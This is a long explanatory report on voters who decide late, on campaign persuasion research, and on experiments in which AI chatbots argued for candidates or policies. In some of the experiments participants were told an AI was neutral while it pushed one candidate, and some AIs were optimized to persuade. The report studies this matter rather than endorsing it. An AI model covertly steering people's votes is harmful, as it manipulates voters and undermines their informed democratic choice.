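# AI Advice to Late Deciders: When It Has Most Influence and What Safeguards Follow

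## Late deciders and how researchers identify them

Some voters have not chosen a candidate or party by the last days before an election, and a growing number of people now ask an AI chatbot how to vote. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) reports a test of such requests, based on the policy preferences of 6,022 people who voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. Suppose a voter's postal ballot is due tomorrow. She has a firm view on the mayor but knows nothing about the two candidates for judge, so she types their names into a chatbot and asks whom to choose. She will probably act on the answer within hours, which leaves little time to check it. How much the advice matters depends first on how many voters are in her position, and estimates of that number vary widely.

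A late decider is a voter who settles on a choice shortly before voting, and many researchers set the cutoff at two weeks. A volatile voter is one whose choice changes between elections or during a campaign. The two groups only partly overlap. A voter can be volatile without deciding late, for example by leaving a party in January and not wavering again before a June election. Someone who agonises until the last evening and then votes as she did last time is a late decider but not volatile. In this report, "assistant" means a general-purpose AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

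Research on voters uses two units that are easy to misread, percentage points and standard deviations. A percentage point measures the difference between two percentages. A party that climbs from 20% to 25% gains five percentage points, although its support grows by a quarter. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. If voters' ratings of a candidate on a scale from 0 to 100 form a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, about two-thirds of the ratings fall between 30 and 70. A message that raises the average to 54 has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

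### Two ways to date a decision

The simplest way to find out when voters decided is to ask them after the election, offering a list of answers such as "in the last week" or "before September". This recall measure needs only one interview, and most of the older research relies on it.

The alternative doesn't rely on voters remembering when they decided. Researchers ask a person before the election how she intends to vote, then ask her afterwards how she voted. She had probably decided by the first interview if the two answers match, but not if they differ or if she had no answer the first time. Researchers can narrow the date of her decision to the gap between two interviews if they use a panel, in which they interview the same people several times before the vote.

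The two methods can disagree about the same person. Here are three invented voters, each interviewed 50 days before an election and again after it:

| Voter | Intention 50 days before | Actual vote | Her or his own account afterwards | Verdict from recall | Verdict from comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Party A | Party A | "In the last week" | Late decider | Settled by day 50 |
| Ben | Party B | Party A | "Months before" | Early decider | Not settled by day 50 |
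| Carla | Don't know | Party A | "In the last week" | Late decider | Not settled by day 50 |

Neither verdict on Ana is obviously wrong. She may have leaned towards Party A all along but felt free to change her mind until the final weekend. In that case, the comparison captures her early preference, while she is reporting when she committed to it. She may also have switched to another party between the two interviews and then back, which the interviews would not detect. Ben, however, has more likely just forgotten.

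Many voters misreport when they decided, in both directions. In *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?*, the economists Le Pennec and Pons (2019) could compare when many voters said they had decided with the choices those same voters had given in earlier interviews. Among voters who said they had known their choice before the campaign, 11% had not yet arrived at it when interviewed in the last 60 days before the election. Errors in the other direction were much more common. In the surveys that started early enough to tell, 66% of those who said they had decided during the campaign had already named their eventual choice two to four months before the election. In *Changing the Clock*, Henderson and Hillygus (2016) offer the plausible explanation that many people decide gradually and so have no single moment to remember.

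### How many decide late

The longest usable series for American presidential elections relies on voters' recall of when they decided. *Late Deciders in U.S. Presidential Elections* (Brox and Giammo, 2009) used the National Election Studies, an academic survey of voters, and counted everyone who reported deciding in the last two weeks, including Election Day. Their share was 20% over the five elections from 1988 to 2004, ranging from 15% in 2004 to 24% in 1992. The earlier estimates collected in the paper range from 10% to 30%. Scholars disagreed even about the same election, with one team putting the 1980 share at 17% and another at about a quarter.

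More recent American figures are lower, though they cover a shorter period. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 159 Politics Survey* (2024), 7% of voters said they had decided in the last week before the 2024 election, and 81% said they had decided before September. On the same question, the last-week figure was 5% for 2020 and 13% for 2016. But in a telephone survey that Pew ran straight after the 2016 election, only about 6% said they had decided in the last week. The telephone interviewers offered a longer list of answers and called about two weeks earlier. Because Pew's two figures for 2016 differ by a factor of about two after only slight changes in method, such estimates deserve a wide margin of error.

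Question wording also matters, at least sometimes. Norton's *When do voters make their decision?* compares two Australian surveys on the 2004 election. The polling firm Newspoll asked people when they "finally" decided, and 49% gave a date during the campaign. The academic Australian Election Study asked when they decided how they would "definitely" vote, and 38% did. A voter who had leaned one way all year could truthfully tell Newspoll that she "finally" decided during the campaign. Wording can't be the whole explanation, however, because the two surveys' figures for 1998 were 50% and 51%.

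The highest recent figure comes from the Netherlands, where many parties compete and several hold similar positions. According to *Belangrijkste bevindingen rapport Veelstemmig* (2026), a summary of the Dutch national election study, 40% of voters in the October 2025 election chose their party on election day or only a few days before. The liberal party D66 did disproportionately well among these voters, which helped it finish first. The full report, NKO's *Veelstemmig*, also notes that most eligible voters said they were interested in politics, about as many as in 2023, so a large share of late deciders does not necessarily mean that the electorate is indifferent.

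Late deciding has become more common in some countries but not in others. Willocq (2019), in *Explaining Time of Vote Decision*, reviews several decades of studies and describes a gradual increase across Western democracies. Brox and Giammo found no such trend in the United States between 1988 and 2004. If anything, more Americans were deciding before the campaign began.

### What happens in the last two months

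To measure when voters decide without relying on their recall, Le Pennec and Pons pooled surveys from 62 elections in ten countries between 1952 and 2017, with about 253,000 observations. Each day before the election, interviewers asked a new group of people how they meant to vote. They interviewed most of them again after the election, on average two weeks later. In surveys supplying 69% of the data, the date of a person's first interview was random. People interviewed 50 days before the election should therefore resemble those interviewed five days before it, and a difference between the two groups should reflect how close the election was.

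Sixty days before the election, 71% of voters named the party or candidate they went on to choose. That share rose to 88% by the day before. Of the remaining 12%, half still gave no choice, and the other half named one but later reported voting differently.

The 17-point rise is the more reliable part of this result. Some people misreport their vote, but a constant rate of misreporting lowers the match between intention and vote by the same amount every day, so it does not affect the difference between days. It does affect the final 12%, which may include both faulty answers and real last-minute decisions. The researchers therefore estimate that the share of voters who made up their minds in the last two months was between 17%, if none of the 12% were true last-minute deciders, and 29%, if all of them were. The share was far higher when people were asked to recall when they had decided. In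 the 45 elections where interviewers also asked this, 48% said during the campaign.

The rise also speeds up as the vote approaches. By a rough calculation from the fitted curve, about seven of the 17 points come in the final two weeks. The average share of voters in these elections who are late by the two-week definition is then between 7% and 19%, depending on how much of the last-day 12% is added. In the United States the daily rise was about two-thirds smaller than elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with the 20% that Americans report from memory, though people still undecided on the last day could account for part of the gap. The researchers' preferred explanation for the smaller rise is the two-party system, because where there are many parties, loyalties are weaker and voters can move to a similar party without crossing to the other side. They did not find that the voting rule mattered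 after allowing for the difference between the United States and the other countries.

Younger voters and voters without a degree converged on their final choice faster than others during these two months, because fewer of them had reached it at the start. Strong party supporters began closer to their final choice and moved less. Voters changed their beliefs about the candidates and their view of which issue mattered most, but hardly changed what they wanted from government. The individual changes did not fully offset one another, so the gap between the vote shares implied by voters' intentions and the final vote shares shrank from 8 percentage points to 3.2.

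The researchers found that televised debates had no effect on the match between voters' stated intentions and their final votes, even among people who said they watched. Close to 65% of respondents reported watching. The study covered 56 debates in 31 elections, and because the debates took place at different distances from polling day, the researchers could separate the effect of a debate from the ordinary late rise in the match. Their margin of error rules out an average debate contributing more than 3% of the two-month rise. The measure would have detected a debate that sent some voters to the left and others to the right, because it registers movement towards a final choice in any direction.

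Le Pennec and Pons conclude from this that the influential information comes from third parties, such as the media, activists, family and colleagues. They infer this by elimination, because they did not measure what each source contributed. An AI assistant would also count as a third party, but their data end in 2017, before voters could ask one for advice.

### Why people wait

The reasons for waiting differ enough that it helps to separate three kinds of late decider: the disengaged, the torn and the tactical.

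Disengaged late deciders have paid little attention and choose only when the election is upon them. Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues described them after following voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the 1940 presidential campaign. The political scientist Russell Dalton later described late deciders more favorably, as educated voters without party loyalties who wait on purpose to gather as much information as possible. Willocq finds more support for the older view. Among individuals, education and political interest still tend to go with party loyalty and an early choice, even though education, independence from parties and late deciding have all risen together in whole electorates. Early CBS News exit polls in 2024 fit this view. Americans who decided in the last week were somewhat younger than the electorate, more often independent than partisan, and similar in profile to people who had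 not voted in 2020.

Torn voters may care a great deal, but they hold strong opinions that conflict, like a Democrat in 1956 who admired the Republican president, Dwight Eisenhower. Researchers call this ambivalence and distinguish it from indifference. Willocq considers it well established that ambivalence delays decisions. Conflicting social ties can also delay a decision, as when a voter's family favors one side and her colleagues favor the other. This pressure seems to affect mainly people who are already ambivalent. Those with a clear preference argue back and decide no later than anyone else.

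A tactical voter may already know which party she likes best. She is waiting to learn which parties have a chance, how large they are likely to be and which coalitions are possible, so more information about party programmes would not help her much. Studies in Germany and Canada found that tactical voters decide later than those who simply vote for their favourite party.

Voters who distrust politics may be a fourth kind of late decider, but the case for them is weaker. Canadian protest voters decided late, and dissatisfied French voters decided somewhat later than others, but studies of the United States, Britain and Australia found no significant effect of trust. Willocq calls the evidence scant and inconclusive.

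Treating late deciders as one group can hide differences among them. When Brox and Giammo compared late deciders as a group with everyone else, they found no difference in political knowledge, media use or interest in the campaign, though late deciders had weaker party ties and cared less who won. They suspected that two opposite groups were cancelling each other out, so they split the late deciders by interest. The interested ones were knowledgeable and attentive, much like people who had decided earlier, while the uninterested ones had little connection to politics. These findings don't show whether late deciders are easier to influence, since a torn voter may already know every argument an assistant could offer.

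The three labels describe decisions better than they describe people. In panel surveys that cover two elections, many voters decide early in one and at the last minute in the next. Timing can also vary between races, as with the woman with the postal ballot, who decides early on the mayor and late on the judge.

### How campaigns shift the date

If the timing of a decision depends on the contest as well as the voter, a campaign should be able to change it. Henderson and Hillygus tested this with a panel that followed Americans through the 2008 presidential race. They counted a person as decided from the first interview after which the person named the same candidate every time, including the vote. By that measure, nearly 58% of voters had decided by April, seven months before the election, and three-quarters had by early September. Ordinary polls that autumn showed fewer than 10% undecided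 at any one time. Because these were not always the same people, a quarter of the electorate could still be unsettled even though each poll showed far fewer undecided.

The study then compared ten battleground states, where the campaigns spent heavily on advertising, with the rest of the country. Voters with little interest in politics decided earlier in the battlegrounds than elsewhere, but location made no such difference for the most interested voters. The contrast was sharpest in June, when the least interested battleground voters who were still undecided had an estimated 43% chance of deciding, compared with 7% for the most interested. An intense campaign apparently delivers information to people who would not have looked for it. Of all voters, 14% decided in the final weeks, and fewer than one in four of those lived in a battleground state. The study estimated that late deciders with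 low interest in those states made up less than 1.5% of the electorate.

This evidence comes from one election with no incumbent running, and the June estimate is imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval of 20% to 68% for the least interested. Brox and Giammo studied five elections and found no link between the volume of campaigning in a state and late deciding. Willocq also cites work showing that close presidential elections have more late deciders than landslides. These results are compatible if a close race gives interested voters a reason to wait while heavy advertising leads uninterested voters to decide sooner, but that is a conjecture. It suggests that disengaged late deciders are likely to remain in places, and in races further down the ballot, that campaigns mostly ignore.

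### Personal deadlines

Almost all of these measures count back from Election Day, which is the wrong reference point for many voters because they vote earlier. According to Pew Research Center, 34% of American voters in 2024 voted in person on Election Day, 32% voted in person earlier, and 35% voted by mail or absentee ballot. In 2004, 80% voted on Election Day. Early voters choose their own deadline, and information that reaches them after they hand in their ballots generally comes too late to affect their vote.

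About two-thirds of mail voters in 2024, or roughly 23% of all voters, had returned their ballots more than a week before Election Day. A voter who makes up her mind and fills in her ballot on the same evening, three weeks before Election Day, counts as an early decider in every two-week series, even though she decided just before voting. The comparison method has the same problem. Le Pennec and Pons kept early voters in their data and treated votes already cast as intentions. That is sensible for tracking an electorate through a campaign, but it records a voter who chose in the last hour before posting her ballot as having decided weeks in advance.

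## Whether late deciders are easier to influence

Undecided voters seem easier to sway than those who decided months ago, but a message can persuade only the voters who take it in.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

The most influential theory of opinion formation, in the judgment of Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, comes from the American political scientist John Zaller. His theory divides persuasion into steps. A person first has to receive a message, which means both coming across it and understanding it. She then accepts or rejects it. This gives a simple formula:

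chance of changing = chance of receiving × chance of accepting once received

People who follow the news closely tend to receive more political messages but accept fewer of them, because they know enough to notice when a message comes from the other side or conflicts with their values. People who ignore the news receive fewer messages but are less able to resist the ones that reach them.

Suppose a newspaper reports that the front-runner for mayor plans to close two fire stations. Three of the front-runner's supporters might react as follows (all percentages are invented).

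| Supporter | Accepts the story once received | Receives it if it runs once | Changes her vote | Receives it if it leads the news for a week | Changes her vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive partisan | 5% | 90% | 4.5% | 100% | 5% |
| Moderately attentive | 30% | 50% | 15% | 90% | 27% |
| Inattentive | 60% | 10% | 6% | 50% | 30% |

If the story runs once, the moderately attentive supporter is the most likely to change her mind. The inattentive supporter would accept the story twice as readily, but she will probably never hear it. After a week of heavy coverage, she becomes the most likely to change her mind. Zaller took the basic idea from an earlier political scientist, Philip Converse. In *Bringing Converse Back In* (1990), he added that a campaign has many messages, and some reach much more of the electorate than others. The most persuadable type of voter can therefore differ from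 one message to the next.

Party loyalty helps voters resist influence, as political knowledge does. So does having many beliefs about the candidates already, because one new fact then counts for little. Late deciders tend to have less party loyalty, which should make acceptance more likely. Reception should be low for late deciders who are disengaged and high for those who are torn, so the model yields no general prediction about it.

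The evidence is better for the reception step than for the acceptance step. Dobrzynska and Blais tested both on the 1988 Canadian election, which turned on a proposed free trade agreement with the United States. Among the most politically aware third of respondents, 65% knew the parties' positions on relations with the United States, compared with 30% of the least aware third. But among people who had received the parties' messages, the more aware were no better at forming an opinion that fitted their values. Voters predisposed against the agreement turned away from it during the campaign at every level of awareness. Their support fell by an estimated 66 percentage points at the bottom of the awareness scale and 55 at the top, whereas the theory implies a larger fall at the top.

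One election can't refute a general theory, and Zaller's predictions depend on how intense and how familiar a message is. Dobrzynska and Blais object that a researcher can too easily decide how intense or familiar a message was after seeing the results. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), Zaller still considered the core of the model sound but accepted that he had overstated the importance of the opinions it explains. Party supporters often adopt their leaders' positions in surveys but give those positions little weight when they vote. People can therefore receive and accept a message without changing their vote.

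### Voters who pay attention and are torn

If reception and acceptance both matter, the voters who respond most to a campaign should be those who follow it and have conflicting opinions about the parties. Fournier, Cutler and colleagues looked for such voters in Ontario's 2003 provincial election in *Who Responds to Election Campaigns?* (2005). Interviewers contacted a new sample of voters every night for four weeks, aiming for 80 completed interviews a night, and reached 2,252 people. This let the researchers match changes in voting intentions to recent campaign events.

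They used a short quiz on political figures to measure how well informed each respondent was. To measure ambivalence, they checked whether a respondent's party loyalty, opinion of the leaders, preferred local candidate and view on tax cuts all pointed towards the party she intended to vote for. They split each measure roughly in half to form four groups, then estimated how each group responded to four kinds of campaign information.

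Only the well-informed and ambivalent group, about a fifth of voters, responded clearly to three of the four. In this group, people who had seen advertisements about the Liberals, including harsh Conservative advertisements that backfired, were about 20 points more likely to favor the Liberals. The leaders' debate moved the group away from the Liberals, but the effect disappeared within a week. The model also predicted a 27% higher chance of voting Liberal when newspapers mentioned health and education, the party's strongest issues, three times as often as taxes and the economy, compared with an even split.

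Opinion polls had a broader effect. After a bad poll for the Conservatives, support for them fell in every group except voters with little information and little ambivalence. The researchers suspect that the polls partly reflected the mood of the campaign, which less informed voters could pick up from the people around them. So voters don't need to follow the news closely to receive a message as simple as who is winning.

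The study has serious limitations as evidence about late deciders. It did not analyze when people made up their minds, and it left out everyone who named no party, including the most obviously undecided. It also measured ambivalence in the same interview as vote intention, so some voters may have looked unconflicted only because they had adjusted their other opinions to fit a recent choice. The largest fall in Conservative support was among the less informed, for reasons the model mostly could not explain.

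A connection to timing is still plausible. *Campaign mixed-message flows and timing of vote decision* (2008) reports that mixed information about the candidates delays the decisions of the most ambivalent voters, even after controlling for their knowledge, interest and partisanship. Many of the voters who responded in Ontario may therefore have been late deciders who were torn between candidates. The opposing side can also win such voters back. The debate effect faded within days, but that would matter little for someone who voted the next morning.

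### Unpredictable or persuadable

Research on American presidential elections between 1972 and 1988 found that voters who chose in the last two weeks were less involved in politics. Party loyalty and the other usual explanations of voting accounted for their choices so poorly that the choices looked nearly random. But Brox and Giammo found that late deciders' choices in the later elections they studied did follow from party identification and views of the economy.

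Even if the choices were close to random, that would not make these voters easy to influence. A voter is unpredictable if a researcher who knows her party, opinions and background still can't guess her vote, whereas she is persuadable if a message would change it. Imagine 1,000 voters who each toss a coin to decide. Nobody could predict their votes, and no advertisement could influence them. By contrast, suppose 900 of 1,000 loyal voters would normally support their party, but only 800 do after news of a scandal. A researcher could have guessed 90% of their votes before the scandal, yet it cut the party's support by ten percentage points.

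A standard statistical model of voting separates the two properties. It gives each voter a score, the sum of her measured reasons for favoring candidate A and a random part, and she votes for A if the score is above zero. Researchers can let the spread of the random part differ between groups. A wider spread among late deciders would mean their measured opinions predict their votes less well.

A wider spread in the random part of voters' scores can make a message more or less effective, depending on where the voter starts. Suppose an advertisement adds 0.2 to everyone's score. If a voter's measured reasons are exactly balanced, the advertisement raises her chance of voting for A from 50% to 58% when the random part has a standard deviation of 1, but only to 54% when the standard deviation is 2. If her measured reasons put her two points below zero, a wider spread makes the advertisement more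 effective. Her chance rises from 2.3% to 3.6% with a standard deviation of 1, and from 16% to 18% with a standard deviation of 2.

The random part is also random only from the researcher's point of view, because it includes every reason the survey didn't cover, such as a tactical calculation or a conversation with a colleague the evening before. If one neighbor talks a voter into supporting A and another talks a similar voter into supporting B, both votes will appear as noise in the model, even though both voters were persuadable.

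The same problem affects studies that look only at party totals. Nearly a quarter of British voters decided during the 1992 campaign, and Hayes and McAllister (1996), in *Marketing politics to voters*, examined which parties gained from them. The Liberal Democrats made a slight net gain, but for all three major parties, gains were offset by losses. Hayes and McAllister concluded that late deciders are very hard to influence and that parties would do better to spend their money in the year or two before an election. But offsetting gains and losses don't show that campaigns moved nobody. If each of two parties wins 50 voters from the other, their totals stay the same although 100 people have changed their votes, and the totals could look the same if late deciders had chosen at random.

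The surveys that Le Pennec and Pons pooled also make it unlikely that voters were choosing purely at random, because individual changes did not fully cancel out. Some common influence probably pushed many voters in the same direction, though these data can't identify it or show that anyone intended it.

Telling persuasion from noise requires an experiment. Researchers would have to first identify undecided voters, then send a message to a randomly chosen half of them and compare how the two halves voted. The halves would vote differently if the message worked, but about the same way if the voters were merely erratic. Researchers couldn't identify late deciders by asking people after the election when they decided, because the message could lead some people to decide earlier and so drop out of the late group. Picking people who decided late in the previous election wouldn't work well either.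 Preissinger (2018) cites research in which about 80% of the late deciders of 1976 had not been late deciders in 1972.

### Campaign contact close to the vote

Many experiments have randomly assigned campaign messages in real elections, though few focus on late deciders. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017) covers 40 earlier studies of American campaigns and nine new ones by Kalla and Broockman. The campaigns reached voters by mail, telephone, doorstep conversation, television or online advertising. In the earlier studies, the average effect of contact within two months of a general election was 0.13 percentage points, or about one vote for every 800 people reached (95% confidence interval -0.29 to 0.55 points).

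This result is much stronger evidence against late persuasion than the British one. The researchers compare people who received a message with similar people who did not, so an opposing campaign can't hide the effect by winning back equal numbers elsewhere without knowing who was in which group.

Low reception might still explain the result, since many people throw campaign mail away unread. Kalla and Broockman addressed this by working with an organization that sends canvassers door to door. Voters first filled in an online survey that appeared unrelated to the canvassing. A canvasser later visited and, once the right person answered the door, delivered either the political message or an unrelated one. The researchers then surveyed both groups again. The comparison included only people who had opened the door, so everyone meant to get the political message had received it. When the researchers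 combined these studies with earlier ones, they found that personal contact in the last two months before an election had an average effect of 0.58 points, with an interval from -0.50 to 1.66.

The canvassers' skill doesn't seem to have been the problem. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, the same organization's visits raised support for its candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. In late August 2016, its canvassing also raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio by about six points. That effect had disappeared by election day, and canvassing closer to the vote had no measurable effect on the same race. Two earlier studies, one of mailings and one of television advertising, found the same pattern. Messages delivered months before the election had an effect that faded, while similar messages near the election had no detectable effect, even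 immediately.

Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by the last weeks of a general election, voters have heard the main arguments from both sides and remembered what they care to remember. Most of them can also use the party label on the ballot to decide how to vote. *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2020) agrees that large effects are very unlikely in real elections. It adds that studies isolating a single message from the noise of a campaign probably exaggerate its influence. The same would apply to a study of a single conversation with an assistant.

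Late deciders could still respond more than the average voter, because the average effect covers everyone the campaigns chose to contact. Suppose one in ten of those voters was a late decider and nobody else moved. An average effect of 0.13 points would then mean an effect of 1.3 points among late deciders, and the top of the confidence interval would mean 5.5 points, or almost 17 for personal contact. Kalla and Broockman found no type of voter who was reliably easier to persuade across elections, but their pooled estimates don't isolate people who were undecided when the canvasser called. There is strong evidence that late contact barely moves the average voter, but much weaker evidence on whether it moves undecided voters.

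### Where late messages do work

The main exceptions are contests in which voters can't rely on a party label. Across experiments on ballot measures, campaign contact moved votes by an average of 3.2 percentage points, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. The average for primary elections, in which all the candidates belong to the same party, was 4.5 points. This effect is less clear than the paper suggests, because the estimate rests on seven results and its interval runs from -1.4 to 10.4. Nearly all these races were competitive, so competition alone doesn't prevent persuasion.

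A small experiment in North Carolina is directly relevant to the voter with the postal ballot who knows nothing about the candidates for judge. In 2016, canvassers talked to voters about the presidential and Senate races, then gave them leaflets about the candidates for governor and for a seat on the state Supreme Court. The court election was nonpartisan, and judicial elections are typical low-information contests, meaning races or ballot measures about which most voters know little. The canvassing had no detectable effect on the presidential or Senate races, but support for the recommended court candidate rose by 0.18 standard deviations, or about nine percentage points by the paper's conversion. The standard error was 0.08, so the true effect could be much smaller, and a follow-up with a weaker design found a similar effect that was not statistically significant. Even so, the leaflets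 seem to have had more effect than the conversations.

Campaigns have occasionally found persuadable voters in partisan races too. One successful mailing went to voters whom a survey had identified as open to changing sides, in a race where the opposing candidate held unusually unpopular positions. In 2016, the canvassing organization ran experiments early in the campaign to learn who responded, then concentrated on similar people. In one state, according to Kalla and Broockman, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polls and experience. The researchers describe the evidence for such exceptions as tentative, and the organization did not assign visits at random in the later stages of that campaign.

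These exceptions suggest that what a voter still doesn't know matters more than the date. *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?* (Broockman and Kalla, 2023) reports four survey experiments that tested this against another explanation, that voters stay loyal to their party even when they learn something new. The researchers showed 291 messages to 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential election. Voters already knew more about the sitting president, Donald Trump, than about his challenger, Joe Biden, so the researchers could compare messages about a more and a less familiar candidate in the same election. People were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about.

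The researchers call this pattern quasi-Bayesian, after the rule in probability theory for updating a belief with new evidence. The less evidence a person has, the more each new piece should change her view. Suppose a voter scores each thing she knows about a candidate from 0 to 100 and rates the candidate by the average. She knows three things about a candidate for judge and 99 about the president, and both averages are 50. Then she learns one more thing about each, which she scores at 80. Her rating of the judge rises to 57.5 and her rating of the president to 50.3, even though she treated both pieces of news the same way.

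This can explain why persuasion fades as an election approaches without assuming that voters stop listening. It also means that two late deciders in the same race could respond very differently. A torn voter who has followed the presidential campaign for a year has little left to learn about it, while a disengaged one might have a lot. But Broockman and Kalla gave people the information in a survey, and a disengaged voter might never come across it during a real campaign.

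### When the voter asks for the message

An assistant could remove that obstacle. Campaigns often contact people who would rather be left alone, whereas a voter who asks an assistant about two judicial candidates has chosen to get an answer. If the three supporters in the fire station example had asked for the information themselves, all three would almost certainly take it in. Their chances of changing their minds would rise to 5%, 30% and 60%, making the least attentive voter by far the easiest to influence. On this reasoning, the near-zero effects of unsolicited contact are weak evidence about the effects of an assistant's advice.

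The door-to-door experiments count against a simple version of that argument. Voters were almost certain to receive the message there too, but the effect near a general election was still around zero. As a helpful adviser might, the canvassers asked each voter which issue mattered most to her, tailored what they said to the answer and described their organization as independent of any party. Debates raise a similar difficulty, because people choose to watch them, yet Le Pennec and Pons found no effect on viewers' choices. So if asking for advice makes voters easier to influence, it must do more than ensure that they receive the message.

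Asking for advice might increase its influence by making the voter more likely to accept it. A voter who asks has usually noticed that she doesn't know something, and she can direct the conversation to that point. A canvasser has to guess what she is missing, and a debate covers whatever the moderators choose. The voter has also picked her own adviser, which may make her less suspicious than she would be of a stranger at the door. Broockman and Kalla's finding supports the part of this argument about missing knowledge, and the North Carolina leaflets fit it too, although the voters had not asked for them. Neither study shows that asking itself increases influence. Choosing an adviser could also reduce influence if people mostly ask questions that confirm what they already think.

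Comparing voters who consult an assistant with those who don't would not show whether its advice changed their votes, because the people who ask may be more conscientious or more undecided, and might have changed their minds anyway after reading a newspaper. A better study would recruit people who are already looking for help shortly before they vote, record their current preferences and randomly vary the answer they get. Half might receive a neutral summary of the candidates and half only instructions for casting a ballot. The researchers would then ask everyone how they had voted. To separate the effect of asking from the effect of the information, they would also need a group who received the same summary without requesting it.

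Such a study would have to be fairly large. In a close two-way race, it would need about 1,600 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference of five percentage points, and almost 10,000 in each group for a difference of two points. Recruiting that many people who are undecided and seeking advice in the last days before they vote would be difficult, especially for a local judicial race, where the existing evidence gives the most reason to expect an effect.

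## How far a conversation with an AI moves a voter, and for how long

In most experiments on AI and voting, researchers recruit people online, record their views, have them chat with an AI that openly argues for one side of a set topic, and record their views again. This kind of conversation is called overt persuasion. The persuasion effect is the average difference in attitude or vote intention between people who received a message and a comparison group who did not. Because researchers start these conversations, the experiments can measure how far an AI moves someone who is already talking to it about politics, but not how often voters have such conversations.

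### Candidates in three countries

The best-known of these experiments took place during national campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked 2,306 Americans to place themselves on a scale from 0, strongly for Kamala Harris, to 100, strongly for Donald Trump. Participants named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them in the election and explained why. They then spent about eight minutes exchanging three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random. The researchers told participants that the AI was neutral, which many voters probably also assume when they ask an assistant for help.

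People who talked with the pro-Trump AI ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who talked with the pro-Harris AI (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7). The gap was 10.0 points in Canada, where the AIs argued for the two main party leaders, and 9.9 points in Poland, where they argued for the two leading presidential candidates.

These gaps are about twice as large as the effect of one conversation, because the two AIs pushed people in opposite directions. In Canada, the typical participant finished at 34 after talking with an AI that favored Mark Carney and at 44 after talking with one that favored Pierre Poilievre, but each AI moved people about five points from where they had started. The Polish results were almost the same. If the two American AIs were equally persuasive, each moved people by only about 1.4 points.

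The smaller American effect fits the finding from the 2020 campaign that people are harder to persuade about candidates they already know well. But the topics also differed. The Canadian and Polish conversations were about policy, whereas half of the American ones were about the candidates' personal qualities, which worked less well. By a rough calculation from the published regression, the American gap was 3.8 points for policy and 1.9 for personality. Even for policy, it was well under half the Canadian or Polish gap.

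The American AIs changed preferences mainly among people who had favored the other candidate. Among people who already supported the AI's candidate, they mainly raised the stated likelihood of voting, by about 2.5 points out of 100. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), which summarizes this research and a companion study, chatbots moved opposition voters by 10 percentage points or more in many cases.

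A shift on a 100-point scale need not change anybody's vote. A referee pointed out in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters Using Human-AI Dialogues* that a committed supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The pro-Harris conversation raised Harris's share by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump conversation raised Trump's by 1.4. In Canada, the corresponding increases were about five points for Carney's party and seven for Poilievre's. These figures measure stated intentions, and the researchers did not observe actual votes.

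### Facts, length and speed

The companion study, which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025, was much larger. According to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), it covered more than 91,000 conversations in which nearly 77,000 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. Larger models were more persuasive, but extra training for persuasion mattered even more. When the researchers combined everything that made a model more persuasive, they estimated an average shift of 16 points, and 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Those estimates are for an AI deliberately optimized to persuade, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary assistant does when a voter asks it a question.

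Both 2025 studies suggest that an AI persuades mainly by supplying information. Lin and colleagues tested this by having some of the Canadian and Polish AIs argue without facts or evidence. The gap between opposing AIs fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. The pro-Nawrocki AI in Poland moved Karol Nawrocki's supporters about three points towards his opponent when it avoided facts. The Polish AI was not clearly less persuasive when it stopped tailoring its arguments to each voter.

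People can supply information too, so it matters whether an AI does this better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Participants rated one of ten British policy proposals, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes with a partner who might be a human or an AI, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

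Compared with that control group, randomly chosen online workers moved people by 4.7 points out of 100, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and spending about eight paid hours preparing. The AI models averaged about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human.

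To narrow the gap, the researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters' average rose to 9.7 points, but this was not a significant improvement. In the same experiment, the researchers also slowed down some of the AIs and shortened their messages. The unrestricted AI produced 294 words in under a second. The restricted AI took 92 seconds to write about 55 words, close to the 54 words a debater had typically written in about 95 seconds.

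With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a confidence interval from -1.7 to 1.6. The AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims predicted persuasion very closely. The number of accurate claims alone predicted it less well, so people seem to have responded to the amount of information whether or not it was true.

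The experiment can't separate the effect of speed from that of length, because the researchers limited both together. A slow AI with long answers, or a fast one with short answers, might have kept part of the advantage. Even with both limits, the AI moved people by nearly ten points, about as much as the best human group. A quick exchange on a phone could therefore still influence a voter, though perhaps less than reading nearly 2,000 words of argument would.

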